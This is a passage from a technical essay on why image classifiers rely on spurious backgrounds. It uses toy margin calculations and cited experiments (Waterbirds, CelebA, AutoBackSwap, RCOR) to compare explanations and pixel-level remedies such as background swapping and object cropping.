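With the same numbers, the first gradient step from zero weights moves w in the direction (1, 5), because each image moves the weights in the direction of its features times its label. Each image's contribution is scaled by 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is its margin. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5, about 75 times smaller. The background supplies almost all of the margin, so the gradient nearly vanishes while the object's weight is still small.

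If 10 of 100 training images break the correlation, with a background feature of −5y, the first gradient step points in the direction (1, 4), so training still starts by relying on the background. But the max-margin rule no longer uses the background. The exceptions have the margin w₁ − 5w₂, and the smallest weights that give both kinds of image a margin of at least 1 are (1, 0). A single exception would have the same effect. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, treat this as a puzzle, since real classifiers rely on the background even though their training sets contain exceptions.

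Spare dimensions can resolve the puzzle. A real representation has hundreds or thousands of further entries, and some combinations of them pick out details that only one training image has, such as a particular pattern of ripples. To imitate this, give each of the 100 images one extra entry of its own, with the value √300 ≈ 17.3 for that image and 0 for all others. (A random pattern of 300 entries of size 1 has the same length.) The smallest-norm rule now has w₁ = w₂ = 1/8, plus a small weight on each private entry. It produces these margins:

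| Image | From the object | From the background | From the private detail | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, usual background | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Training, unusual background | 0.125 | −0.625 | 1.5 | 1 |
| New, usual background | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.75 |
| New, unusual background | 0.125 | −0.625 | 0 | −0.5 |

The rule has memorised the ten exceptions and still relies on the background. Its training accuracy is 100%, but it misclassifies every new image with an unusual background. Its squared norm is 0.125, compared with 0.25 for the best rule that puts no weight on the background, so memorising ten images requires a smaller norm than ignoring the background.

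The gradient also shows this. When a small gradient step on the ten exceptions raises their margins, 300 parts of each increase come from the image's private detail, 250 from a lower background weight and 10 from a higher object weight. Lowering the background weight shrinks the margins of the other 90 images, and their gradients then push that weight back up.

The outcome depends on how easily the classifier can memorise training images. If the private details had a squared length of 30 instead of 300, memorising would be harder. The object would then contribute 0.55 and the background 0.36, so the classifier would label new images with unusual backgrounds correctly, with a margin of about 0.2.

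Real networks seem to memorise in this way. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces training accuracy on minority groups to a small set of neurons that hardly affect accuracy on the majority groups. Test accuracy on the minority groups stays poor.

### Rival explanations and their experiments

The oldest explanation below that is specific to neural networks is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, call a feature simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes with it. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a vehicle, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. Shuffling the vehicles left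 their scores essentially unchanged, although one of these networks could reach 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone.

The bias can lead networks to use a less accurate feature when a better one is available. In another experiment, a simple feature predicted 95% of labels and each of several complex features predicted all of them. The networks used only the simple feature and stayed at about 95% test accuracy, but reached 100% when the researchers removed that feature.

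This is strong evidence that a network can ignore a feature it is able to learn. But Shah and colleagues assume that backgrounds are simple by their definition, without measuring whether they are. Simplicity also can't explain the worked example, where a single straight boundary is enough to classify with either feature.

Nagarajan and colleagues therefore studied tasks in which the object feature is linear and predicts every label. They identify two causes, which they call skews. The *geometric skew* comes from a regularity they observed in digit and photograph datasets: the more images a linear rule has to separate, the larger its weights must be. The few exceptions therefore need much smaller weights than the whole training set. A rule can save norm by using the background for the majority and the object features only for the exceptions. If the background feature is ±1, its weight in the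 max-margin rule is at least

1 − 2√(‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖)

where w_min and w_all are the smallest object-only weights that separate the exceptions and the whole set. With a ratio of 0.04, the background's weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the background then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify any image with a margin of 1.

The *statistical skew* appears even when the max-margin rule ignores the background, because gradient descent approaches that rule very slowly. The background's share of the score shrinks roughly as 1/ln t, where t is training time, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. To isolate this effect, the researchers made two copies of every picture, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that didn't, then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change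 the max-margin rule, but networks trained on the duplicated set still relied more on the spurious feature.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) emphasises memorisation more. An *overparameterised* model is larger than it needs to be to fit every training image. In the paper's analysis, the object feature is noisier than the background feature. A model that uses the object must memorise the noisy images throughout the training set, while a model that uses the background needs to memorise only the images whose background is unusual for their class. If those images are rare, the background rule has the smaller norm.

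They tested this with a loss that gives each group equal total weight. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while wide networks that fitted every training image had worst-group errors above 60%. The Waterbirds test used logistic regression on random combinations of features from a frozen encoder. The worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations and at least 42.4% with enough combinations to fit every training image.

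Giving minority groups more weight fails in large models because, once a model can fit every image, training approaches the same max-margin rule whatever the weights. Discarding majority images until all groups are the same size does change the rule. On CelebA, this reduced a wide network's worst-group error to 15.1%, using 3.4% of the data. But with the ordinary average loss, worst-group error was high at every model size, so overparameterisation can't be necessary for background reliance.

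Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, confirmed this in a setting close to the worked example. They trained a linear model on 1,000 samples with 300 entries each. One entry was the label itself, one was a spurious feature ten times as large that matched the label 90% of the time, and the rest were random noise. The model fitted all the training samples by memorising the exceptions to the spurious correlation, even though it had fewer weights than samples. Its accuracy was below 40% on data with that correlation reversed.

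Puli and colleagues attribute reliance on the background to a preference for large margins in training. An object-only rule gives every image the same margin, so they changed the loss to penalise margins that are too large. Four versions of this loss raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. Without group labels for tuning, accuracy rose from 69.1% to between 74.5% and 78.7%. These are averages over only two training runs, but all eight results were improvements.

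The rule can still use the background under this remedy, as it does in the worked example, where all 100 training images have a margin of exactly 1. Puli and colleagues show that equal margins guarantee the object-only rule in their linear setting only if there are more images than dimensions. They acknowledge that in larger models several rules have equal margins, so something else must determine which one training produces.

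Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give a further reason to doubt that margins are the only cause. They analyse linear networks trained with squared error, which penalises scores that are too high as well as too low. Images fall into clusters, and large clusters share the spurious feature. If the cluster centres have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a cluster with share π of the data gets a weight of π/(σ² + π), where σ² is the variance within clusters. Clusters with 45% and 5% of the data get weights of 0.31 and 0.05 if σ² is 1, but 0.98 and 0.83 if σ² is 0.01. The imbalance therefore comes mostly from the variance within clusters, and it remains when margins are controlled.

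*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. In synthetic images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a ResNet-18 relied on the larger shape even when that shape's colour predicted the label less well. In networks trained on versions of Waterbirds, enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on birds shown against mismatched backgrounds. These results are the most direct evidence that backgrounds have an advantage because of how much of the image they fill, and they fit the earlier finding that unfamiliar scenes reduce accuracy most for small objects.

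Their theory gives a rough estimate of how availability trades off against predictivity. For a network with one hidden layer, and under several approximations, the feature with the larger product a·μ has more influence, where a is availability and μ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the predictivity. An object feature that is right 99% of the time has μ = 2.33, and a background feature that is right 95% of the time has μ = 1.64, so the background would have more influence if it were more than about 1.4 times as available.

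Hermann and colleagues also found that linear models have almost no bias towards available features, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues. The difference probably comes from the data. In the linear experiments without bias, the classes overlap, so the loss has a single best rule, and making a feature five times larger only makes its weight five times smaller. When a rule can fit every image, many rules are equally good, and the preference for a small norm rewards whichever feature is largest. (Whitening, which rescales a representation so that every direction has equal variance, removes this advantage.)

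Most of these explanations are compatible, and several correspond to numbers in the worked example. The 5 represents availability, the 10 exceptions create the skew, and the 300 determines how hard memorising is. The explanations lead to different remedies. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues would discard majority images, Puli and colleagues would change the loss, and the results of Hermann and colleagues suggest shrinking or fading the background. No experiment described here measures how much each cause contributes in ordinary photographs, and Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that there is no single mechanism.

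### When the network learns the object, and how training settings matter

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) makes the "little gradient left" step precise for a two-layer network that learns its own features. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither is informative alone and the network has to combine them. A third input matches the label in most examples. The paper proves that the network learns the third input first, exponentially fast, and that the resulting large margins then suppress learning of the other two. If examples where the third input doesn't match the label become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows, accuracy on them tends to zero, while accuracy on the majority tends to 100%. This happens even with enough data to learn the true rule when the third input is absent.

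If exceptions remain a constant share of the data, the simulations suggest that the network eventually learns the true rule too, in separate neurons, without forgetting the spurious one. This evidence is preliminary, but it matters for repairing a classifier by changing only its head, because that works only if the encoder has learned to represent the object.

Weight penalties can increase background reliance. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) measure this reliance by replacing the object with an unrelated one and calculating how far the output still follows the original label. For linear regression with more samples than features, reliance is zero on average without a weight penalty, but adding a penalty creates it. They prove that the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where reliance still increases with the penalty, so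 tuning for ordinary test performance selects a model with some background reliance. They also show that a model with many random features behaves like one with an extra penalty. However, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that stronger penalties improved worst-group error in large models trained with equal group weights, probably because the penalty made memorising harder. The best penalty therefore depends on whether the model can memorise the exceptions.

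The optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects which features a classifier learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that the common optimiser Adam finds more varied features than plain gradient descent and does better on datasets with spurious correlations. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports mixed results for a newer optimiser, Muon, on images of digits with an added pixel that gave away the label. Muon did worse than plain gradient descent when the pixel was faint and better when it was bright. It learns features at more even rates, which helps if the spurious feature is dominant and hurts if the object is. In the CelebA experiments of Puli and colleagues, changing only the learning rate and weight penalty moved worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. Comparing a repair method with a poorly tuned baseline can therefore make the method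 look much better than it is.

### What the labels leave open

All of these preferences matter most under complete correlation. Write oᵢ for the object and bᵢ for the background in training image i. There is then an object rule g and a background rule h with

g(oᵢ) = h(bᵢ) = yᵢ for every i

The two rules give the same output on every training image, so they have the same loss under any loss function that compares outputs with labels. Reweighting the images or collecting more of the same kind doesn't change this. In the worked example, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1/5) give identical scores on all the training images. Only the preference for small weights, which is unrelated to birds, favours the rule that uses the background.

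This is a case of *underspecification*. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad consider sets of models that all have low training and validation loss but make different predictions outside the training distribution. They define the degree of underspecification as the share of the model class, by volume, that the largest such set takes up. They demonstrate underspecification with collages of four small pictures, where any one picture is enough to determine the label. A model trained in the ordinary way used only a few pixels of one picture, a handwritten digit. It scored about 99% when the digit alone predicted the label and about 50% (chance) when only one of the other pictures did. Retraining from other random starts doesn't help much, since Shah and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles still depended only on the simplest feature.

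When the background matches the label in most but not all training images, a rule that uses the background alone misclassifies the exceptions. But a rule that uses the background and memorises the exceptions classifies every training image correctly, so its reliance on the background can be detected only by testing it on exceptions kept out of training.

Four practical sources can supply the missing information:

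- **Masks** make it possible to remove the background or to paste the object onto new ones, which breaks the correlation. They do not show which entries of a latent representation carry the background.
- **A few counterexamples**, such as labelled cows on sand, directly contradict the background rule. Ten of them are plenty for choosing between a finished object rule and a finished background rule, because the background rule gets all ten wrong. Adding the same ten to a large training set may achieve little, since the network can memorise them.
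- **Unlabelled images from the place of use** show which new combinations of object and background occur. Two rules that agree on the training set will disagree on these images, and one can train models to disagree there on purpose. But the images do not show which model is right, so someone still has to label a few of them or inspect the models.
- **A verbal description of the background**, such as "water or forest behind the bird", lets a person or a vision-language model sort the training images into groups. Under complete correlation the minority groups are empty, so there is nothing to rebalance, and the description is useful only for finding the background feature and removing it. It also covers only the backgrounds that someone thought to name.

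## Removing or replacing the background in the pixels

The most direct way to get an object-only rule is to edit the image. One can cut out the object and classify it alone, or paste it onto so many other backgrounds during training that the background no longer predicts the label. Both need a mask or a box around the object, which automatic tools can now draw for most everyday objects.

Replacing the background works even when background and class are perfectly correlated in the training data. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with no minority-group images. Ordinary training reached 33.4% accuracy in the worst group. Replacing the backgrounds raised this to 92.2% and took about four hours of hand labelling. A method that works on the latent representation is more difficult, so it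 is worth using only if it beats this result or works where nobody can draw a mask.

Some latent methods learn to divide the representation of a scene into "slots", vectors that each stand for one object. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* found that these methods separated objects less accurately than ordinary segmentation models. On synthetic scenes of 11 to 23 objects, the best slot method's masks overlapped the true ones by 29.9% on average, compared with 63.8% for a segmenter called HQES. On a set of generated objects with misleading backgrounds, SigLIP classified 71.5% correctly with slot masks and 78.5% with HQES masks. The comparison slightly favours segmenters, because they learn from labelled masks and slot methods don't, but that matters little to someone who only needs the masks.

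### Finding the object

A detector returns boxes and a segmenter returns masks. Many accept a text prompt, so "dog" is enough for a dataset of dog breeds. If the classes range from screws to volcanoes, no single prompt covers them, and the class name can't be used as the prompt at test time because the class is unknown.

Text prompts can fail to locate the object even during training, when the label is known. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, measured the overlap between detected and true boxes as intersection over union. For "hard disk drive", the overlap was 21% with a text prompt and 81% with a prompt that averaged features from clear example pictures. Example pictures worked better for 651 ImageNet classes, and text worked better for 307.

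Without a prompt, the tool proposes every object in the picture, so a further step is needed to choose among them. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* isolates each candidate, classifies it, and picks one by a score such as the uncertainty of an ensemble of classifiers. Accuracy can come close to 100% on Waterbirds and UrbanCars if the choice is right. But one of the paper's two scores uses the true label, which is available only in experiments, and the paper describes choosing the mask as the unsolved part.

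### A box or a tight mask

A bounding box keeps some background in its corners, while a tight mask removes nearly all the background but may also cut off a leg or a beak. In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) trained separate ConvNeXt classifiers on whole images, on boxes, and on tight cut-outs.

| Test images | Whole image | Box | Tight mask |
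|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) | 90.3% | 91.3% | 89.2% |
| FungiTastic (mushroom species) | 43.2% | 43.1% | 39.0% |
| Hard ImageNet, usual backgrounds | 97.3% | 97.6% | 95.4% |
| Hard ImageNet, unusual backgrounds | 81.3% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| Spawrious, backgrounds switched | 43.2% | 91.3% | 95.3% |

Hard ImageNet consists of 15 classes with strong links between object and background. Spawrious contains generated pictures of four dog breeds. In the version used here, all training dogs of one breed share one kind of scene, and the test set switches the scenes. The tight mask outperforms the box only on Spawrious, where breed and scene are completely correlated in training. A box seems the better default unless the background is misleading, in which case even the background left in the box's corners hurts performance.

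A mask that is slightly too large is better than one that is slightly too small. Roder and Schweighofer found that masks with a generous margin barely lowered worst-group accuracy, while masks that covered only the inside of the bird lowered it sharply. A mask that is too small removes parts of the bird and may also leave them in the background, where they end up in pictures of other birds. The small effect of generous masks is still slightly surprising, because they keep a rim of the old water around each waterbird.

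### Classifying cut-outs or retraining on composites

Write x for the image, m for a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and c for the classifier. Classifying the cut-out means computing

c(m · x)

The background's pixels never reach the classifier, so they can affect the output only through the mask. The classifier doesn't strictly need retraining, but the segmenter has to run on every new image, and a bare cut-out may differ from the images the classifier was trained on. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) greyed out backgrounds and found the largest losses in adversarially trained ResNets and in SimCLR, a network trained without labels. Vision transformers had only small losses.

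The alternative is to train on composites,

m · x + (1 − m) · b

where b is a random background. The finished classifier then takes ordinary photographs and needs no segmenter, and an occasional bad mask spoils one training image instead of one prediction. However, nothing forces the classifier to ignore the background. It only stops being useful in training, so the swap test is essential.

The way composites are made strongly affects accuracy. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) trained ViT-S, a small vision transformer, to classify ImageNet photographs. Training on cut-out objects pasted onto other training photographs gave 31.6% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for ordinary training. Varying the size of the pasted objects more widely raised this to 43.0%. Removing the old object from each background and filling the hole raised it to 68.7%, presumably because the picture no longer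 contained a second object that contradicted the label. Mixing in a growing share of unedited photographs raised it to 81.2%, and small refinements to 81.4%.

Mixing unedited photographs with the composites brings back the correlation between object and background, so training still partly rewards using the background. This drawback does not show up in the accuracy figure. Nauen and colleagues found that their mixture reduced the background gap and raised the accuracy of the larger ViT-B by 16 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong. For a strictly object-only rule, I would expect training on composites alone to be safer, but somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs.

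Varied backgrounds seem to matter more than realistic scenes. In a smaller experiment, Nauen and colleagues got the best accuracy by drawing backgrounds from all classes instead of from the object's own class, even if the resulting scene was odd.

### AutoBackSwap

Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, trains on composites and is designed for datasets that lack a full set of masks. For Waterbirds, it works as follows.

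1. One person divides 287 training images into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and marks the patches that contain bird.
2. A small secondary network learns from these images to predict, for each patch, how likely it is to contain bird. It then processes the whole training set.
3. Two thresholds turn the predictions into two masks. The bird's cut-out includes only patches that are very likely to be bird, and the background includes only patches that are very likely not to be. Doubtful patches go into neither.
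4. An image generator, AOT-GAN, fills the hole in each background.
5. During training, the program picks a bird, picks one of the two labels at random, and picks a background from an image with that label. It rotates, resizes and shifts the bird before pasting it.

Step 5 needs no background labels. If all waterbird photographs show water, choosing a label at random amounts to choosing water or land at random, so each bird appears on both equally often. Drawing uniformly from all backgrounds also works, with 91.7% worst-group accuracy. Land is then more common than water, but in the same proportion for both types of bird.

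The table gives worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Full training set | No minority-group images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Minimising the worst group's loss (Group DRO) | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Refitting the last layer on balanced groups (DFR) | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang, Adam and Goldenberg's method, with full masks | 85.7% | 79.1% |
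| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

When the training set has no minority images, so that class and background are completely correlated, Group DRO and DFR do worse than ordinary training, while AutoBackSwap scores less than a point below its result on the full training set. AutoBackSwap's 2.3-point lead over DFR on the full set is about as large as the margin of error from 642 test images, but its 13-point lead under complete correlation is far larger. With a vision transformer, AutoBackSwap scored 89.8% under complete correlation, compared with 21.4% for ordinary training.

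Two things make the Waterbirds result somewhat less convincing. The test images are birds pasted onto scenes, so they resemble AutoBackSwap's training images more than real photographs would. Roder and Schweighofer also tuned their settings partly on worst-group accuracy in the version of the dataset that has minority groups, then used the same settings for the version without those groups.

The other two datasets consist of generated pictures, with no pasting in the test set. On Spurious Vehicles, where each vehicle type appears in new surroundings at test time, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2% with coarse patches and to 90.1% with full segmentation masks. The gains on Spawrious varied. AutoBackSwap matched ordinary training on one of the easy tasks (88.9% and 89.1%) and raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 64.3% on one of the hard ones. CLIP reached 79.9% on that hard task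 without any training on the dataset, so replacing backgrounds is not always better than starting from a stronger model.

The quality of the filling mattered little. Using the image's average colour or its scrambled pixels instead of AOT-GAN lowered worst-group accuracy by about 2 points. These simpler fills could therefore be useful in radar, microscopy and other fields for which no generator exists.

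### Combining the object with the whole image

Janouskova and colleagues argue against discarding the background. Their 2024 method trains one classifier on boxes around objects and another on whole images, then combines their predictions. The detector that finds the boxes needs a prompt such as "mushroom", and for ImageNet they had to use each image's true label as the prompt. Their 2025 method, RCOR, removes this requirement by using a detector that proposes objects of any kind.

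For each proposed box k, the detector gives an objectness score wₖ, which measures how much the box looks like one complete object. The classifier gives a confidence pₖ in its best label for the crop. RCOR picks the box with the largest product wₖpₖ. It then uses that box's label if

wₖpₖ > w₁p_full

and otherwise uses the label for the whole image. Here w₁ is the highest objectness score in the picture and p_full is the confidence for the whole image. If the chosen box also has the highest score, the weights cancel and the more confident prediction wins.

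The table shows accuracy for two classifiers, neither retrained on crops. "Uncommon surroundings" refers to the harder half of CounterAnimal, and ObjectNet contains household objects in unusual positions and places.

| Classifier and input | ImageNet | Hard ImageNet | Uncommon surroundings | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, whole image | 82.4% | 81.3% | 71.6% | 10.4% | 25.7% |
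| ConvNeXt, box | 82.2% | 76.4% | 77.6% | 30.0% | 39.3% |
| ConvNeXt, combined | 83.4% | 81.3% | 77.7% | 25.6% | 37.9% |
| SigLIP 2, whole image | 82.1% | 74.4% | 82.4% | 60.9% | 60.7% |
| SigLIP 2, box | 77.2% | 57.3% | 83.0% | 64.6% | 59.4% |
| SigLIP 2, combined | 82.4% | 73.1% | 84.3% | 65.9% | 64.0% |

The combination keeps or slightly improves accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images and keeps most of the gain on shifted ones. For EVA-02, a much larger model, it lowers ImageNet accuracy from 90.1% to 89.3% but still helps on ImageNet-A.

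These gains may not come from handling the background better. Trimming the edges of every picture, without any detector, gave ConvNeXt 11.8 of its 13.6 extra points on ObjectNet and 5.1 of its 6.0 on animals in uncommon surroundings. Enlarging the object may therefore explain much of the improvement on both. It can't explain most of the gain on ImageNet-A, where trimming gave only 3.4 of 19.6 points.

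Averaging two classifiers also helps when both take the same kind of input. In the 2024 experiments on mushrooms, combining an object classifier with a whole-image classifier gave 48.3% accuracy, while combining two whole-image classifiers gave 48.5%. On Hard ImageNet's unusual backgrounds, the object and whole-image pair reached 88.8%, compared with 82.9% for two whole-image classifiers and 86.6% for two box classifiers, so the two kinds of input did complement each other there.

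A rule that combines predictions from the crop and the whole image still depends on the background. If a gull's crop gives "waterbird" with 70% confidence, but the forest behind it makes the whole-image classifier 90% confident of "landbird", the combined prediction is "landbird". On Spawrious, a ConvNeXt trained on boxes reached 94.3%, but adding the whole-image prediction lowered this to 83.0%. If the background matched the label in every training image, a classifier that relied on it was never wrong in training, so its confidence doesn't show when the background is misleading.

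### What an object-only rule gives up

The argument for using context is strongest when the object is hard to recognise. Janouskova and colleagues show a car that CLIP labels "plug" when given only the crop and "car" when given the whole picture. They also cite an ImageNet experiment in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly labelled nearly 75% of the images that a classifier trained on objects got wrong.

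On pictures like the half-hidden bird from the previous section, an object-only rule is right 75% of the time. The best rule for the training distribution follows the background whenever it conflicts with the object, and is right 95% of the time. If a share q of the backgrounds match when the classifier is deployed, that second rule's accuracy on these pictures is q, so using the background helps if q is above 75% and hurts if it is below.

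The disagreement is mostly about whether q can be reliably known. For a fixed camera at one lake, q can be measured, and an object-only rule discards useful evidence. For a classifier that strangers will use on pictures from anywhere, q is unknown and may differ between users, so I think the object-only rule is safer. It also loses little accuracy when the object is clear. On ImageNet images with reliable labels, the 2024 paper reports 92.0% for both boxes and whole images, although the true label was used to help place the boxes.

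Some mistakes are also worse than others. Janouskova and colleagues describe how their classifier confidently identified a mushroom even with the mushroom masked out, probably because a training photograph showed a similar hand from a similar viewpoint. They advise against eating a mushroom if the prediction from the object is uncertain, even if the other predictions are confident.

A system can also use context without the classifier learning it from pixels. FungiTastic records the habitat of each mushroom. Janouskova and colleagues reweighted the classifier's probabilities by how often each species occurs in that habitat, which raised accuracy from 44.0% to 48.2% for crops and from 43.5% to 47.3% for whole images. Anyone who moves the classifier to another region can replace or drop these habitat frequencies, but would have to retrain the network to change a link it had learned between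 moss and a species.

### How pixel methods fail

The most common failure is missing the object. SAM 3, a recent segmentation model, found no dog in a few Spawrious pictures where the dog was tiny, and detectors perform poorly on thin spiders. On Hard ImageNet, a ConvNeXt retrained on boxes reached 72.3% with automatic boxes and 80.9% when the detector was given the true label, compared with 81.3% for whole images. Most of the deficit with automatic boxes therefore came from boxes in the wrong place. Many systems classify the whole image when detection fails. This brings back background reliance for small and hidden objects, where it tends to be worst, so evaluations should count these cases and report their accuracy separately.

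A mask's outline can also reveal the class. In the 2024 experiments on dog breeds, a classifier trained on backgrounds with a dog-shaped hole reached 51.3% accuracy, compared with 7.8% when the hole was rectangular. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls this "class information leakage". *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found it in classes with a distinctive shape. Blacking out sunglasses or an obelisk lowered accuracy much less than masking them with a method designed to hide the outline.

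This is often harmless for a cut-out, because a gull's shape is a feature of the gull itself. It is harmful when the outline depends on the background, for example if a segmenter regularly includes reflections on water. The swap test should therefore run the segmenter again on every composite instead of reusing the original mask.

Pasting an object onto a new background leaves its own traces. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) lists mismatched light, shadows, colour, scale and perspective. Networks pick up such traces. In *Learning a Discriminative Model for the Perception of Realism in Composite Images* (2015), a network trained on one set of composites mainly learned to detect their sharp edges. *DeePaste* (2021) cites earlier work in which blurring the edges clearly improved results on real images. Nauen and colleagues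 gained only 0.1 points from blurring, perhaps because they had already mixed in real photographs.

Traces of editing are most dangerous when they predict the label. If someone fills a missing group by pasting waterbirds onto land and leaves the other images unedited, a pasted edge predicts "waterbird". Every class should therefore go through the same editing. Even then, the network may use the edge to find the object and do worse on photographs without one. Filled holes also need to be checked for traces. *TopNet* (2023), which presents a network that suggests where to place an object in a scene, compared the network's responses with the filled regions and found a close match in only about 14% of cases. A high share would have suggested that the network was detecting the filling.

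Masks help little when the spurious feature is part of the object. In CelebA, hair colour correlates with gender. A mask could keep the hair and remove the face, but the pixels that show the hair's colour also show its length and style, which indicate gender. If the label is gender, hair colour is part of the person, so masking out the background doesn't remove it. Roder and Schweighofer state that their method doesn't address such features. The sign of this failure is a classifier that passes the background swap but still has low worst-group accuracy.

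### Why the problem is tractable in pixels

All of these methods rely on the object occupying a region of the image. Each pixel belongs mostly to the object or mostly to the background, so a binary mask can separate the two, whatever the classifier later computes. The person drawing the mask doesn't need to know which features the classifier uses or whether the background correlates with the label. This is why 287 roughly marked images can be enough, and why complete correlation between background and label is no obstacle, since a person can outline a gull without ever having seen one on land.

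The separation of object and background pixels isn't perfect, because a forest can tint a gull green and water can reflect the gull. But errors are easy to find because people can look at the edited images. Roder and Schweighofer set their two thresholds by inspecting a random sample of cut-outs and backgrounds. Someone who knows nothing about the network can look through a hundred composites in a few minutes and notice a missing beak, a leftover wing or a strip of lake.

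## Why object and background are harder to separate in latent space

A person can see a leftover strip of lake in a composite image, but can't spot it by looking at the image's latent representation. For ResNet-50, this representation is a list of 2,048 numbers. They aren't labeled as describing the gull or the lake, and many may describe both. A mask marks pixels, so it can't show which numbers describe the gull after the encoder has combined information from all over the image.

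### Coordinates that mix object and background

In the toy classifiers so far, object and background each had their own entry of z, so setting one weight to zero produced an object-only rule. An encoder could just as well compute two mixtures. Let o be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, let b be +1 for water and −1 for land, and let

z₁ = (o + b)/√2

z₂ = (o − b)/√2

The mixtures z₁ and z₂ keep all the information, because o = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. An object-only rule is still linear, with equal weights on z₁ and z₂.

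Under complete correlation, o = b in every training image. Then z₂ is always zero, so only the weight on z₁ affects the training scores. A margin of 1 requires w₁ = 1/√2, while w₂ can take any value:

score = o(1/2 + w₂/√2) + b(1/2 − w₂/√2)

The score is o when w₂ = 1/√2 and b when w₂ = −1/√2. Both rules, and every rule between them, fit the training images perfectly. The smallest-norm rule has w₂ = 0 and uses object and background equally.

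| Image | z₁ | z₂ | Object-only score | Background-only score | Smallest-norm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Landbird on land | −1.41 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Waterbird on land | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Landbird on water | 0 | −1.41 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The smallest-norm rule scores both labels equally on both mismatched groups, so any small imbalance, such as a slightly larger background feature, determines their labels. Gradient descent can't improve on this, because the gradient for w₂ is proportional to z₂, which is always zero in the training data. Without a weight penalty, w₂ keeps its random starting value.

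Mixing the coordinates doesn't change which rule training prefers, since the smallest-norm rule would also be (o + b)/2 if o and b were the two entries. But mixing makes the rule much harder to repair. If one entry held b, someone who knew which one could delete it, whereas here deleting z₂ leaves o + b and deleting z₁ leaves o − b. Routine compression can even make the repair impossible. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the training data vary most, so it would discard z₂. Even if bird and background matched in only 95% of equally balanced training images, z₂ would account for just 5% of the variance.

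Real encoders do have some reason to favour particular coordinates, because many of their nonlinear steps act on one entry at a time. But even an entry with one clear meaning can mix object and background. An entry that responds to both gulls and waves could mean "seaside", and would still be useless for an object-only rule. (Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a longer list of mostly zero entries, are an attempt to learn cleaner coordinates.)

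### What unlabelled images and matched pairs can identify

*Identifiability* theory asks whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine the hidden quantities that produced it. For unlabelled data, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that if several independent factors generate every image, infinitely many other sets of factors generate exactly the same distribution of images. In these other sets, every factor changes when any one of the original factors does. The mixed coordinates z₁ and z₂ are a simple case. If o and b were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, z₁ and z₂ would be too, so an algorithm that looks for independent factors couldn't tell which pair was the original.

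The theorem applies when nothing restricts how the factors produce the image. A method may exploit the structure in real images, but only if its assumptions about that structure are right. To test this in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors. The theorem still holds, but the experiments are dated because they used small generative networks of a kind that few people would now use as an encoder.

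A classifier's training set has labels as well as images. Under complete correlation they don't help, because the label equals both o and b.

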